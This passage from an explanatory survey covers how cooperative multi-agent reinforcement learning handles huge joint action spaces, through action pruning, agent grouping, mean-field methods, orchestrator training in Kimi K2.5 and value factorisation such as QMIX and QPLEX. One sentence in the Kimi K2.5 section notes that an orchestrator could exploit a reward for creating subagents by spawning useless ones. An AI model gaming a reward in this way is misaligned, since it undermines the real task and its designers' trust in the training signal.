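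"RODE: Learning Roles to Decompose Multi-Agent Tasks" also reports tests on the three hardest scenarios with parts of the method removed. When each role had a random list of actions, RODE did no better than QMIX, a standard method that combines separate values for each agent into a value for the team. It performed about as well as QMIX when it kept the roles but did not restrict their actions and used ordinary networks for choosing actions. It did much better when the lists grouped actions by their effects, even with ordinary networks. The gain therefore came mainly from restricting each role to related actions, rather than from the roles themselves or shorter lists alone.

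In *R3DM*, Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed lists prevent effective coordination. Their method links roles to agents' likely future behaviour, and it raised win rates in StarCraft II by up to 20% over existing methods. It changes several things about how agents learn roles, so this improvement doesn't show how much harm the fixed lists cause.

### Pruning by language models

A language model can supply knowledge about a task that a designer would otherwise have to write down. When Liu, Yang and colleagues described their game of zeros and ones to GPT-4, its output was that all agents should choose 1. Removing 0 from every agent's list of actions would solve that game immediately, because only the best joint action would remain.

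eSpark uses GPT-4 to write short programs that limit which actions an agent can take in each situation. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the programs for mistakes. eSpark trains a team with each of 16 programs, keeps the best team, and gives GPT-4 a report on that team's performance to help it write better programs. It repeats this ten times, starting each round from the best team so far. The restrictions apply only during training, so the final agents can use all their actions.

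In a simulation of inventory management, each agent decided how much of one product to order. The researchers added several kinds of pruning to independent policy-gradient learners and measured the average change in profit:

| Who or what decides which actions to remove | 100 products | 500 products |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +2.1% | −0.5% |
| A standard restocking rule | −25.9% | +15.5% |
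| A simple upper limit | −23.2% | −32.7% |
| GPT-4 (eSpark) | +39.1% | +29.7% |

Bad restrictions did lasting harm even though the agents got all their actions back after training. The same restocking rule reduced profits with 100 products and raised them with 500, so a rule that works for one team may fail for another.

Repeated selection of the best team accounts for some of eSpark's gains. In a traffic-light simulation, eSpark reduced average delay by 9.7%, but a version without GPT-4 reduced it by 9.1%, so pruning added little there. With 100 products, the version without GPT-4 reduced profits by 2.8%, so GPT-4's contribution mattered much more.

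eSpark's results with 500 agents are consistent with the limit on how many actions a team can search. Even with two actions each, 500 agents have about 3 × 10^150 joint actions, so eSpark can't have made the joint set small enough to search. It probably succeeded because the agents got useful feedback from their individual orders and pruning improved the orders they tried. Liu, Yang and colleagues caution that eSpark may struggle when rewards are rare, because GPT-4 then gets little information about what to change. eSpark also works only for teams of identical agents.

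One safeguard against bad pruning is to make pruned actions unlikely instead of impossible. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model selects actions that suit the current goal, and the other actions keep a small probability in case the selection is wrong. This protects a single agent better than a team. If each pruned action has a 1% probability, one agent would try a particular pruned action about once in 100 steps, but three agents that all need pruned actions at the same step would try the right combination only about once in a million steps.

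## Letting groups act as one and splitting them during training

Giving each agent fewer actions reduces A but leaves N in the exponent. A designer can reduce the exponent itself by making several agents take the same action. Suppose a rule sorts the N agents into G groups, and every agent in a group takes the group's action. The team then has A^G joint actions, however many agents it has. For StarCraft units with 17 actions each, the numbers are:

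| Groups (G) | Joint actions (17^G) | Chance that random choice gives every unit the same action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | certain |
| 2 | 289 | 1 in 17 |
| 4 | 83,521 | 1 in 4,913 |
| 8 | about 7 billion | 1 in 410 million |
| 80 (every unit on its own) | 2.7 × 10^98 | 1 in 1.6 × 10^97 |

When the whole team acts as one group, every random draw is a coordinated move. Eight of the 17 actions are attack-moves, so 80 marines acting as one group advance together on 47% of random draws. Grouping also makes random moves cancel out less. If G groups of equal size move independently, the team's average move has a typical size of σ/√G instead of σ/√N. In the earlier example of 100 robots taking 300 random steps, the team's centre typically moved 1 cell when every robot chose separately. It would move 5 cells with four groups and 10 with one.

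These savings depend on a fixed rule for forming the groups. There are about 6 × 10^23 ways to divide 80 marines into two groups, so a team that also had to search for the right division would face an exponential problem again.

### The Growing Action Spaces algorithm

Farquhar and colleagues start with the whole team as one group and split it during training. Level 0 has one group, level 1 has two, and level 2 has up to four. The algorithm forms the groups by *k-means clustering* of the units' positions on the map. To split a group in two, k-means places two centres, assigns each unit to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average position of its units, and repeats the last two steps. The only task knowledge in this rule is that nearby units are more likely to need to coordinate.

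Units move and die, so the groups change from step to step. A label such as "group 2" could then refer to different units each time, which would make learning harder. To limit this, the algorithm starts each clustering from the previous step's centres and includes the grouping in the network's input.

At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a level using a number α that rises during training. When α is 0.3, for example, it picks level 0 with probability 0.7 and level 1 with probability 0.3. In the StarCraft experiments, α stayed at 0 for the first 5,000 network updates and then rose by 1 every 10,000 updates. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first 10,000 updates, by which point α had only reached 0.5, so the team did its most random exploration with one or two groups. The level stays the same for a whole episode. If it could change partway through, a team that had split up could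 reach states that a single group never could, and the one-group values would have to cover those states too.

Experience from a coarse level can also train the finer ones. If a single group attacks to the left, four groups could have done the same by all choosing that action, so the result is valid experience for them as well. The reverse doesn't hold, because a single group can't attack on the left and retreat on the right at the same step.

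Reusing experience this way requires an *off-policy* method, which can learn about one policy from data that another produced. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the best action available in the next state, regardless of what the team did there. Farquhar and colleagues used a version that adds the actual rewards from several steps before applying the value estimate, to speed up learning. Those rewards depend partly on the policy that collected them, so the coarse data may bias the finer values somewhat.

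The finer levels also inherit value estimates. When a group splits, each new group g starts from its parent's value for the same action and learns a correction Δ:

Q_{ℓ+1}(s, a_g) = Q_ℓ(s, the parent group takes the same action) + Δ_ℓ(s, a_g, g)

Suppose the whole team's value is 6 for "attack east" and 4.5 for "move north". After a split, the front group's corrections are zero, and the rear group learns a correction of +2 for "move north", perhaps because moving north takes it around the enemy's flank. The rear group's value for moving north is then 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. The corrections start out small, so a newly split group behaves much like its parent.

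The team's value is the average of its groups' values. If the front attacks east and the rear moves north, the average is (6 + 6.5)/2 = 6.25, which is higher than the 6 for everyone attacking east. Averaging is a simple form of value factorisation, and it lets each group pick its own best action. With four groups and 17 actions each, this requires comparing 4 × 17 = 68 values instead of 17⁴ = 83,521.

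### StarCraft battles with 50 to 100 units a side

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in five battles, with five random seeds each:

| Learning team | Opponent |
|---|---|
| 50 hydralisks | 50 hydralisks |
| 80 marines | 80 marines |
| 80 marines | 85 marines |
| 60 marines | 65 marines |
| 95 zerglings | 50 marines |

The armies started at random locations. A script controlled the opponent, which held its position until a unit came within range and then attacked the closest one. The learning team had to find the enemy and attack a prepared defence, so it was at a disadvantage even when the armies were equal in size. It chose new actions about once per second of game time. It earned rewards for damage and kills, plus 8 for destroying the whole enemy army, and a draw or timeout counted as a loss.

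Teams that trained as a single group throughout learned quickly but levelled off at a fairly low win rate, because one group can't position itself well. Teams split into four groups from the start explored poorly, especially when the enemy outnumbered them. The growing method, which moved from one group to four, did better than both in all five battles. Its teams learned to form a wall or a curve around the enemy and to attack from several sides at once. The paper shows win rates only as learning curves, so the ranking of the methods is easier to read than the size of the differences between them.

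The four-group teams had only 83,521 joint actions at each step but still struggled to explore. The groups had to cross the map over many steps and arrive together, and four independent random choices seldom keep them together for even one step. Starting with one group made it much easier to get the whole army to the enemy.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the growing method with *Mix & Match*, Czarnecki and colleagues' earlier method, which gradually shifts from a simple policy to a more complex one but learns a single value function for the mixture. In the battle with 80 marines on each side, Mix & Match learned faster and reached the same final level. It did worse in the other four battles, and where it failed, it usually attacked head-on. The comparison has some weaknesses, since Farquhar and colleagues tuned all the methods on the 80-marine battle and left out the compute-intensive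 automatic tuning that the original Mix & Match used. In the published version of the paper, they add that the two methods also differ in their basic learning algorithm and in how they explore.

They also tested versions of their own method with parts changed:

| Change | Effect in StarCraft |
|---|---|
| Each level learns only from its own episodes | Somewhat worse on average, by an amount that varied between battles |
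| New groups don't inherit their parent's values | Much worse in both battles tested |
| Updates can also use the best value from a coarser level | Little difference |
| Splitting continues beyond four groups | Slightly worse final performance |

The second row suggests that grouping and a gradual schedule weren't enough by themselves, and that the finer levels also needed good starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss beyond four groups. Their network described the map as a coarse grid, which made smaller groups harder to represent. With more groups, it was also more common for too few units to survive to fill them all. They saw no fundamental barrier to further splitting, but the experiments don't show that it can continue until each unit is controlled individually. For 80 marines, that would take at least seven rounds of splitting, and the main results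 used two.

### When neighbours need different roles

Each army in these battles had only one type of unit, and units mostly benefited from moving with their neighbours. Other tasks require neighbours to act differently from each other. Suppose eight robots, each with six actions, stand in four pairs. In each pair, one robot must hold a gate while the other lifts a box, and the team earns a reward only if all four pairs do this in the same time step. Either robot can take either role.

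| How the robots choose | Joint actions | Chance of success per random draw |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 6 | 0 |
| Four groups, each containing one pair | 1,296 | 0 |
| Eight separate robots | about 1.7 million | 1 in 104,976 |
| Two groups, each with one robot from every pair | 36 | 1 in 18 |

Grouping by position makes success impossible until every robot acts separately, so all the early training is wasted. It could even do harm if failed attempts carry a penalty, because the team would learn that "everyone hold" and "everyone lift" are both bad, and the separate robots would inherit those low values. Grouping by role works very well, but it requires knowing which robots should share a role.

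*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies when teams benefit from agents behaving differently. In its setup, one function combines the agents' efforts on each task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the sum of the agents' efforts on it, the team earns 1 whether both agents split their effort evenly or each specialises in a different task. If the score is the larger of the two efforts, splitting evenly earns 0.5 and specialising still earns 1. Whether different roles help therefore depends on how the reward combines the agents' efforts.

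Sharing a policy is less restrictive than sharing an action, because agents with the same policy can still draw different actions. But *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a shared policy can be exponentially worse than the best joint policy as the team grows, if it doesn't properly distinguish between agents that need different actions. Suppose, for example, that a particular half of the team must hold and the other half must lift, but all N agents draw independently from the same probabilities. Their best option is to choose each action half the time, which succeeds with probability 2^(−N). This is 1 in 256 for eight agents and about 8 × 10^(−25) for eighty. The problem disappears if the policy's input includes each agent's identity or some other relevant difference.

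Several newer methods form groups more flexibly. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts*, also use k-means on positions, but the learner chooses the number of groups at each step instead of following a schedule. Each group picks one of 11 short scripts, such as "attack the nearest enemy" or "lure the enemy". A shared script is less rigid than a shared action, because two marines attacking their nearest enemies may fire at different targets. Eight marines have 11 joint choices as one group and 11^8, or about 214 million, as eight separate groups. The method performed competitively with standard deep learning methods in six battles and needed less training. But these battles, one of which had only four marines on each side, were much smaller than those of Farquhar and colleagues, so the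 results are weak evidence about armies of 80.

Other methods group agents by their behaviour rather than their location. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (2025) describes a system that summarises each agent's recent history after every episode and uses these summaries to split groups in two. Both halves inherit the parent's policy network, and groups can merge again, so an unhelpful split can be undone. *HYGMA* (2025) also clusters agents by their state histories, and uses a stability threshold to limit how often the groups change. These methods could group robots with the same role even if they are far apart. But agents in a group can still choose different actions, so the methods don't reduce the number of joint actions to A^G.

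### Counting actions instead of naming agents

In some tasks, all that matters is how many agents choose each action. If three firefighters must go to one fire and five to another, any three can go to the first. The agents are then *interchangeable*, and the counts describe everything relevant about a joint action.

We can count such lists by writing the N agents as dots in a row and inserting A − 1 dividers to separate the actions. Each arrangement of dots and dividers gives one list of counts, so the number of lists is C(N + A − 1, A − 1), the number of ways to choose positions for the dividers.

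| Team | Joint actions | Lists of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 6 actions | 7,776 | 252 |
| 7 agents, 6 actions | 279,936 | 792 |
| 80 agents, 2 actions | 1.2 × 10^24 | 81 |
| 80 agents, 17 actions | 2.7 × 10^98 | 6.6 × 10^17 |

For a fixed number of actions, the number of lists grows only polynomially with team size, roughly as N^(A−1). With 17 actions, doubling the team from 80 to 160 agents multiplies the number of lists by about 30,000 and the number of joint actions by 2.7 × 10^98. Even so, 80 agents have 6.6 × 10^17 lists, which is far too many to try, since testing a million per second would take about 21,000 years.

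Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, used counts to plan for a police force facing more than 1,000 protesters at three sites. The police need to know how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters are at each site, but not who they are. Using counts, together with other simplifications, let the researchers compute a plan in about six hours. The best earlier method for this kind of problem handled five agents in total without such structure.

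Sonu and colleagues keep separate counts for each type of agent, which increases the number of possible lists of counts. With two actions, 80 agents of one type have 81 possible lists, while two types with 40 agents each have 41 × 41 = 1,681. If every agent is its own type, the number is A^N again.

*Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to firefighting teams of up to 50 agents with as many as 1.27 × 10^30 joint actions. To save more time, each agent predicts the behaviour of only some of its neighbours and extrapolates to the rest. With 50 neighbours, an agent needs to model at least 34 to estimate the share taking each action to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, or at least 18 to estimate it to within 0.2.

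These two studies concern planning with a known model. For a team that has to learn, counts reduce storage but don't make independent random choices more likely to succeed. "All seven robots lift" is one of only 792 lists of counts, but seven robots choosing independently still produce it only once in 279,936 steps on average. If the team instead drew a list of counts uniformly at random and then assigned the actions, all seven would lift once in 792 steps on average. The robots would then have to share a random draw rather than explore separately.

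Counts can describe neighbours with different roles, which a single group can't, but they don't specify which agent takes each role. In the task with four pairs, 70 joint actions have four robots holding and four lifting, but only 16 of them put one holder and one lifter in every pair.

### Responding to the average neighbour

*Mean-field* methods use the same idea in learning. In Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent learns a value for its own action combined with the average action of its neighbours. If an action is written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 elsewhere, the average is the share of neighbours choosing each option. For a fixed number of neighbours, these shares contain the same information as the counts.

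Yang and colleagues justify this in three steps. They assume that an agent's value is an average of terms, each depending on the agent and one neighbour:

Q_j(s, a) = (1/n) Σ Q_j(s, a_j, a_k)

where the sum runs over agent j's n neighbours. They then write each neighbour's action a_k as the average action ā plus a deviation, and expand each term around ā. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel exactly. The second-order terms remain, but they are bounded if the value function is smooth, and they should mostly cancel if the neighbours are similar. This leaves

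Q_j(s, a) ≈ Q_j(s, a_j, ā)

In one illustration, nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid each choose "up" or "down" and earn more when more of their four neighbours make the same choice. The share of neighbours choosing "up" can take five values, so a table indexed by an agent's own action and this share needs 2 × 5 = 10 entries. A table over all nine agents' actions would need 2^9 = 512 entries.

The approximation suits this game because every neighbour contributes separately to the reward, but it works badly for the lifting task. If 80 robots must all lift together, the reward for a robot that lifts is 0 when 78 of its 79 teammates lift and 1 when all of them do. The average action differs by just over 1% between the two cases. A smooth function of the average would have difficulty fitting this jump in reward, and a sum of terms for pairs of robots can't represent it.

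*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the assumptions behind mean-field control, a related approach: the agents are interchangeable, each has only a small influence on the others, and the population is large. A robot that holds a gate open for the whole team violates the second assumption, even if the robots are physically identical.

Mean-field methods also leave the exploration problem largely unsolved. The convergence proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that the agents try every combination in the value table infinitely often. When 80 agents choose uniformly at random between two actions, the share choosing the first action stays between about 39% and 61% on roughly 95% of steps. The agents therefore almost never experience the extremes, even though each is only one entry in a short table.

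Some methods combine averages with groups. *Natural Actor-Critic Converges Globally for Hierarchical Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019) divides a varied population into groups of interchangeable agents and gives each group its own average. *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025) learns the groups from agents' states, observations and actions, and periodically updates them. It uses one average within each group and a separate calculation for differences between groups. This handles varied teams better than a single average, but agents still choose their actions individually.

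### Training only the orchestrator

Teams of language models offer another way to reduce the number of learners. In an *agent swarm*, one model, the *orchestrator*, divides a task and creates subagents to work on the parts. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), the orchestrator can give each subagent its own role, model, tools and instructions during the task. The subagents can therefore do quite different things, unlike the units in a StarCraft group.

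The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained such a system. Only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator treats their answers as observations. Moonshot chose this design because a shared reward makes it hard to tell which agents caused a success or failure. Some subagents may do bad work even when the final answer is correct, or good work when it is wrong. Training all the agents at once can also be unstable, and fixing the subagents means the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to teammates that are also learning.

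The orchestrator can still get stuck doing everything with a single agent, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. To prevent this, Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents. Since the orchestrator could exploit that reward by creating many useless subagents, Moonshot also rewarded subagents for completing their subtasks. Both added rewards shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the final result.

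Moonshot also limited the number of *critical steps*, which measure how long the work takes when subagents run in parallel:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

The sum runs over the stages of the task. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, that stage has 41 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 20, 21 and 21 steps reduces this to 22. Adding subagents helps only if it shortens the longest job.

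The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other public industrial system in its sample whose developers disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. It cites Moonshot's figures of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

| Test | K2.5 as a single agent | K2.5 agent swarm |
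|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (gathering information from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. These results show that the trained swarm beat a single agent, but they don't isolate the benefit of keeping the subagents fixed. Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from spreading information across several agents' limited working memories. A single K2.5 agent that cleared its history when the history grew too long scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm.

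The tasks also differ from the joint lift because subagents that search different websites can succeed or fail separately, so the orchestrator can get useful results from a division of work that is only partly right. The orchestrator starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about dividing up tasks, so it doesn't have to discover a sensible plan by drawing assignments uniformly at random.

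## Scoring and choosing joint actions without listing them

Grouping shrinks the set of joint actions by making agents act alike. A team can instead keep all A^N joint actions without comparing them one by one if its value function consists of small parts. An algorithm can then find the largest total value by working on the parts. If the value estimates are inaccurate, the chosen joint action may be poor.

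### Coordination graphs

In many tasks, each agent's choice directly affects only a few others. Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, therefore wrote the team's value as a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents. A *coordination graph* has a node for each agent and a line between any two agents that share a term. Their example is a ring of four agents:

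Q = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₄) + Q₃(a₁, a₃) + Q₄(a₃, a₄)

Suppose four robots each pick one of two radio channels. The team earns 3 points if robots 1 and 2 use different channels, 3 points if robots 2 and 4 do, and 4 points if robots 1 and 3 do. It earns another 2 points if robots 3 and 4 use the same channel. No joint action earns all four rewards.

*Variable elimination* finds the best joint action by removing one agent at a time. Robot 4 appears only in Q₂ and Q₄, so its best choice depends only on robots 2 and 3. If those two use different channels, robot 4 can copy robot 3 and earn 3 + 2 = 5. If they use the same channel, robot 4 does best by using the other channel and earning 3. A table of these results, e₄(a₂, a₃), replaces robot 4 and both of its terms.

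Robot 3 is next. If robots 1 and 2 share a channel, robot 3 takes the other one, which gives 4 + 5 = 9. If they use different channels, robot 3 still does best by differing from robot 1, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. Adding Q₁ gives 9 if robots 1 and 2 share a channel and 7 + 3 = 10 if they don't. Working backwards from the 10 puts robots 1 and 4 on one channel and robots 2 and 3 on the other, so the team gives up only the smallest reward.

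With two channels there are only 16 joint actions, so elimination saves nothing. With six actions per robot, removing robot 4 means comparing six options for each of the 36 pairs of actions by robots 2 and 3, which takes 216 sums. Removing robot 3 takes another 216, robot 2 takes 36 and robot 1 takes 6. The total is 474 sums, compared with 1,296 joint actions, and each further robot in the ring adds only 216. A chain, in which the two end robots aren't linked, needs even fewer sums.

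| Agents with six actions | Joint actions | Sums for a chain | Sums for a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,296 | 114 | 474 |
| 7 | 279,936 | 222 | 1,122 |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 690 | 3,930 |

Removing an agent that shares terms with w others at that point takes A^(w+1) sums. The largest w that occurs is called the *induced width*, and with that w, removing all N agents takes at most about N × A^(w+1) sums. For a fixed width, this total grows only linearly with the size of the team, but it grows exponentially with the width.

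The number of sums depends heavily on the order of elimination. Suppose one agent is linked to 19 others that have no links among themselves. Removing the 19 first takes 690 sums, as in a chain. Removing the central agent first creates a table over all 19 others and takes 6^20 sums, one for every joint action. If every agent is linked to every other, no order avoids this. The same is true of the joint lift, because its reward is a single term that depends on all the robots.

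Guestrin and colleagues tested the method on computer networks in which each agent decided whether to reboot one machine. With 30 machines there were about a billion joint actions and more than 10^28 states. For each combination of network type and value function they tested, the running time grew only linearly with the number of agents. They could not run one combination, a ring of rings with terms for pairs of neighbours, because its width was too large.

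These agents planned with a known model, so they had nothing to discover. In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr extended the approach to agents that learn the terms from experience. Elimination computes the maximum in the Q-learning update, and each agent then adjusts its own term using the team's shared error. The standard guarantee for Q-learning requires the team to try every joint action in every state infinitely often, which almost never happens in large tasks.

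A coordination graph can nevertheless make exploration much more informative if the reward is a sum of pair terms. For 20 agents in a ring with six actions each, such a sum has 1 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 25 = 601 independent numbers: a constant, five per agent and 25 per pair. In a single state with noise-free rewards, 601 well-chosen trials would therefore be enough to calculate the value of all 3.7 × 10^15 joint actions. However, the learner has to know the graph, and the trials have to return different rewards, because a long run of zeros from failed joint lifts provides almost no information.

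### One value per agent

The simplest factorisation has no links at all. A *value-decomposition network* (VDN) adds up one value per agent:

Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + … + q_N(s, a_N)

If each agent maximises its own term, the sum is also maximised, because switching any agent to its own best action never lowers the sum. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives this proof.

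*QMIX* replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the agents' values. The network's weights can change with the state but are never negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value:

∂Q/∂q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

This again lets each agent pick its own best action. Both methods need only N × A comparisons instead of A^N. Unlike elimination, they require no messages between agents when the team acts.

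Building the team's value from per-agent values limits what the value function can represent. VDN adds the agents' values, so it can't represent even a two-robot lift that earns 1 if both robots lift and 0 otherwise. Under VDN, the values of (lift, lift) and (stay, stay) must add up to the same total as those of (lift, stay) and (stay, lift), but here the totals are 1 and 0. QMIX can represent this lift exactly, for example by taking the smaller of the two agents' values.

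QMIX fails when an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what its teammates do. When two robots meet at a narrow door, for example, each should go only if the other waits. The lift has the same problem if lifting alone incurs a penalty, because lifting is then the best action when the partner lifts and the worst when it doesn't. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) calls value functions with this dependence *nonmonotonic*.

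Some methods combine QMIX with a graph, but use the graph to share information rather than to search. In *SACHI*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) link every pair of agents and let each agent use learned summaries of its teammates' observations before it picks an action. The method matched or beat the best of twelve alternatives on all five tasks tested. Each agent's value estimates draw on more information, but the agent still chooses by comparing the values of its own actions, as in ordinary QMIX.

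### How QMIX can miss the best joint action

Mahajan and colleagues trained QMIX on a game with two agents and three actions each. The agents tried all nine joint actions equally often. Each cell shows the true payoff, followed by the value that QMIX learned in brackets:

| First agent | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 (6.08) | 0 (6.08) | 10 (8.95) |
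| B | 0 (6.00) | 10 (5.99) | 10 (8.87) |
| C | 10 (8.99) | 10 (8.99) | 10 (11.87) |

Both agents choose C and receive a reward of 10, although (A, A) would give 10.4. More data would not help, because the error comes from the form of the value function. For A to be each agent's best action, QMIX must assign it at least as high a value as C whatever the partner does. But when the partner chooses B, A gives a reward of 0 and C gives 10.

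Training minimises the total squared error. The closest fit that ranks (A, A) highest has to give the value 6 to all five joint actions that include B, for a total squared error of 120. A fit in which both agents prefer C can reduce the error to about 67.

Mahajan and colleagues generalised the example to N agents with at least three actions each. The best joint action pays R + δ, z joint actions close to it pay 0, and the other g pay R. Their first theorem states that with uniform visits, QMIX learns a worse joint action whenever

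0 < δ ≤ R [ √( g(z + 1)/(g + z) ) − 1 ]

In the table, R = 10, z = 2 and g = 6, so the formula allows any δ up to 5. Even if the reward for (A, A) were 15, QMIX would still choose a worse joint action. The possible loss grows with the number of agents. If each agent has three actions, the best joint action's reward could be about 2.4 times R with five agents and 3.3 times R with ten.

The second theorem covers epsilon-greedy exploration for T steps, with epsilon falling to a final value v. It states that QMIX learns a worse joint action with probability at least

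1 − e^(−Tv²/2) − (A^N − 1) e^(−Tv²/(2(A^N − 1)²))

provided that

0 < δ ≤ R [ √( g(1 + vz/((2 − v)(g + z))) ) − 1 ]

The probability rises with v. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed number of steps, more exploration lowers QMIX's chance of learning the best action. But their proof omits a division by g + z under the square root. When that division is restored, no positive δ meets the condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee failure in any game.

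A direct calculation for VDN shows that more exploration can still do harm. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) explains that the training error gives more weight to joint actions the agents take more often. When agents explore independently, the best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average reward against the partner's current behaviour, exactly as an independent learner would.

The table therefore has the same problem as the penalty game. If both agents currently favour A and explore at rate ε, A averages 10.4 − 3.6ε while C always earns 10, so they abandon the best joint action if ε is above 0.11. If they currently favour C, no exploration rate makes A look better than C. So training centrally with a factored value does not remove relative overgeneralisation.

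### Repairing the factorisation

*Weighted QMIX* gives some joint actions more weight in the training error, so that fitting the best one accurately matters more than fitting the rest. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that some weighting always makes the best policy recoverable. But *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ideal weights depend on which joint action is best, and finding it requires scanning all A^N. Practical versions therefore approximate the weights. The centrally weighted version compares joint actions with the one QMIX currently rates highest, and the optimistic version relies on QMIX's own values.

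*QPLEX* makes the value function itself more flexible. In simplified form, it is

Q(s, a) = V(s) + Σ λ_i(s, a) [ q_i(s, a_i) − max q_i ]

where each λ_i is positive. The bracket is zero for an agent's own best action and negative for any other, so the agents can still maximise separately. Because λ_i depends on the whole joint action, the cost of one agent's departure can vary with what its teammates do.

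Huang and colleagues compared several methods on a game in which (A, A) gives a reward of 8 and (C, C) gives 7.9. The reward is −12 if only one agent chooses A, and 0 for all other joint actions. To move from (C, C) to (A, A) without that penalty, both agents must switch at once.

| Method | Learned value of (A, A) | Learned value of (C, C) | Chosen joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | −8.11 | 7.90 | (C, C) |
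| Optimistically weighted QMIX | 16.27 | 16.79 | (C, C) |
| QPLEX | 9.68 | 9.69 | (C, C) |
| ResQ | 8.04 | 7.97 | (A, A) |
| POW-QMIX | 8.00 | 7.95 | (A, A) |

ResQ adds a correction that depends on the joint action, and POW-QMIX is Huang and colleagues' own method. Centrally weighted QMIX also chose (A, A). The agents picked every action uniformly at random during training to keep exploration out of the comparison, so the table shows which methods can use complete data but doesn't test whether they can collect it.

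POW-QMIX trains a second network, similar to QPLEX, to recognise joint actions that might be at least as good as the current choice, then trains QMIX only on those. It checks only the joint actions in its training data, so it avoids scanning the whole joint action space. In a predator-prey game with a penalty of 5 for uncoordinated captures, it reached a return of 40, while QMIX, VDN, QPLEX and ResQ all scored 0 and centrally weighted QMIX scored 8. The second network added 15 to 20% to the training time.

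The more flexible methods can still fail to settle on the best joint action. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the way the current choice shapes the next round of training. A joint action is a *stable point* if training that starts from it leads back to it. In weighted QMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not a stable point. QPLEX can have several stable points that are worse than the best joint action. In ResQ, the best joint action is the only stable point, but it is only weakly stable, so training can find it and then lose it.

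Tao and colleagues' remedy is to choose in several rounds. After each round, the training target becomes the improvement over the previous choice, with anything worse set to zero:

target = max( Q(s, a) − Q(s, previous choice), 0 )

In one example, the best joint action pays 8 but has neighbours that pay −12, and the first round settles on a joint action that pays 5. Subtracting 5 from every payoff and setting negative results to 0 gives a new target of 3 for the best joint action and 0 for everything else. The −12 payoffs no longer lower the best joint action's score, so the second round selects it. The method needs a separate network to estimate the value of whole joint actions, and the subtraction can reveal a better joint action only if that network has already valued it correctly.

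Another option is to drop the requirement that each agent's own best action be part of the team's best joint action. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) reports similar or slightly better results without it on three StarCraft scenarios. But the agents then have to search for the best joint action every time they act, often using another network.

Tao and colleagues note that QMIX suits the usual StarCraft benchmark because one unit's action in a single step has little effect on the battle. Good results there are therefore only weak evidence that QMIX would work in tasks where all agents must change their actions at the same time.

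### Choosing one agent at a time

Agents can also choose in turn, each given the earlier choices. In *multiagent rollout*, Dimitri Bertsekas's planning method, the team starts from an existing policy. The first agent tests each of its A actions in simulation while its teammates follow that policy, and keeps the best. The second agent then tests its A actions with the first agent's choice fixed, and so on through the team. This takes N × A tests instead of A^N. With accurate simulation, the resulting policy is never worse than the starting one.

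It can still miss the best joint action. In the climbing game, agents that start from (c, c) switch to b one after the other, as the independent learners did, and stop at a payoff of 7 because neither can improve on it alone.

In the hidden-combination game with five agents and six actions each, one pass takes 30 tests. If agents keep their current action unless another looks better, the pass finds the reward only when at most one agent starts with the wrong action. Only 26 of the 7,776 possible starting joint actions meet this condition.

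A learned policy can work in the same order. An *autoregressive* policy draws each agent's action from probabilities that depend on the actions before it:

p(a₁, …, a_N | s) = p(a₁ | s) × p(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × p(a_N | s, a₁, …, a_(N−1))

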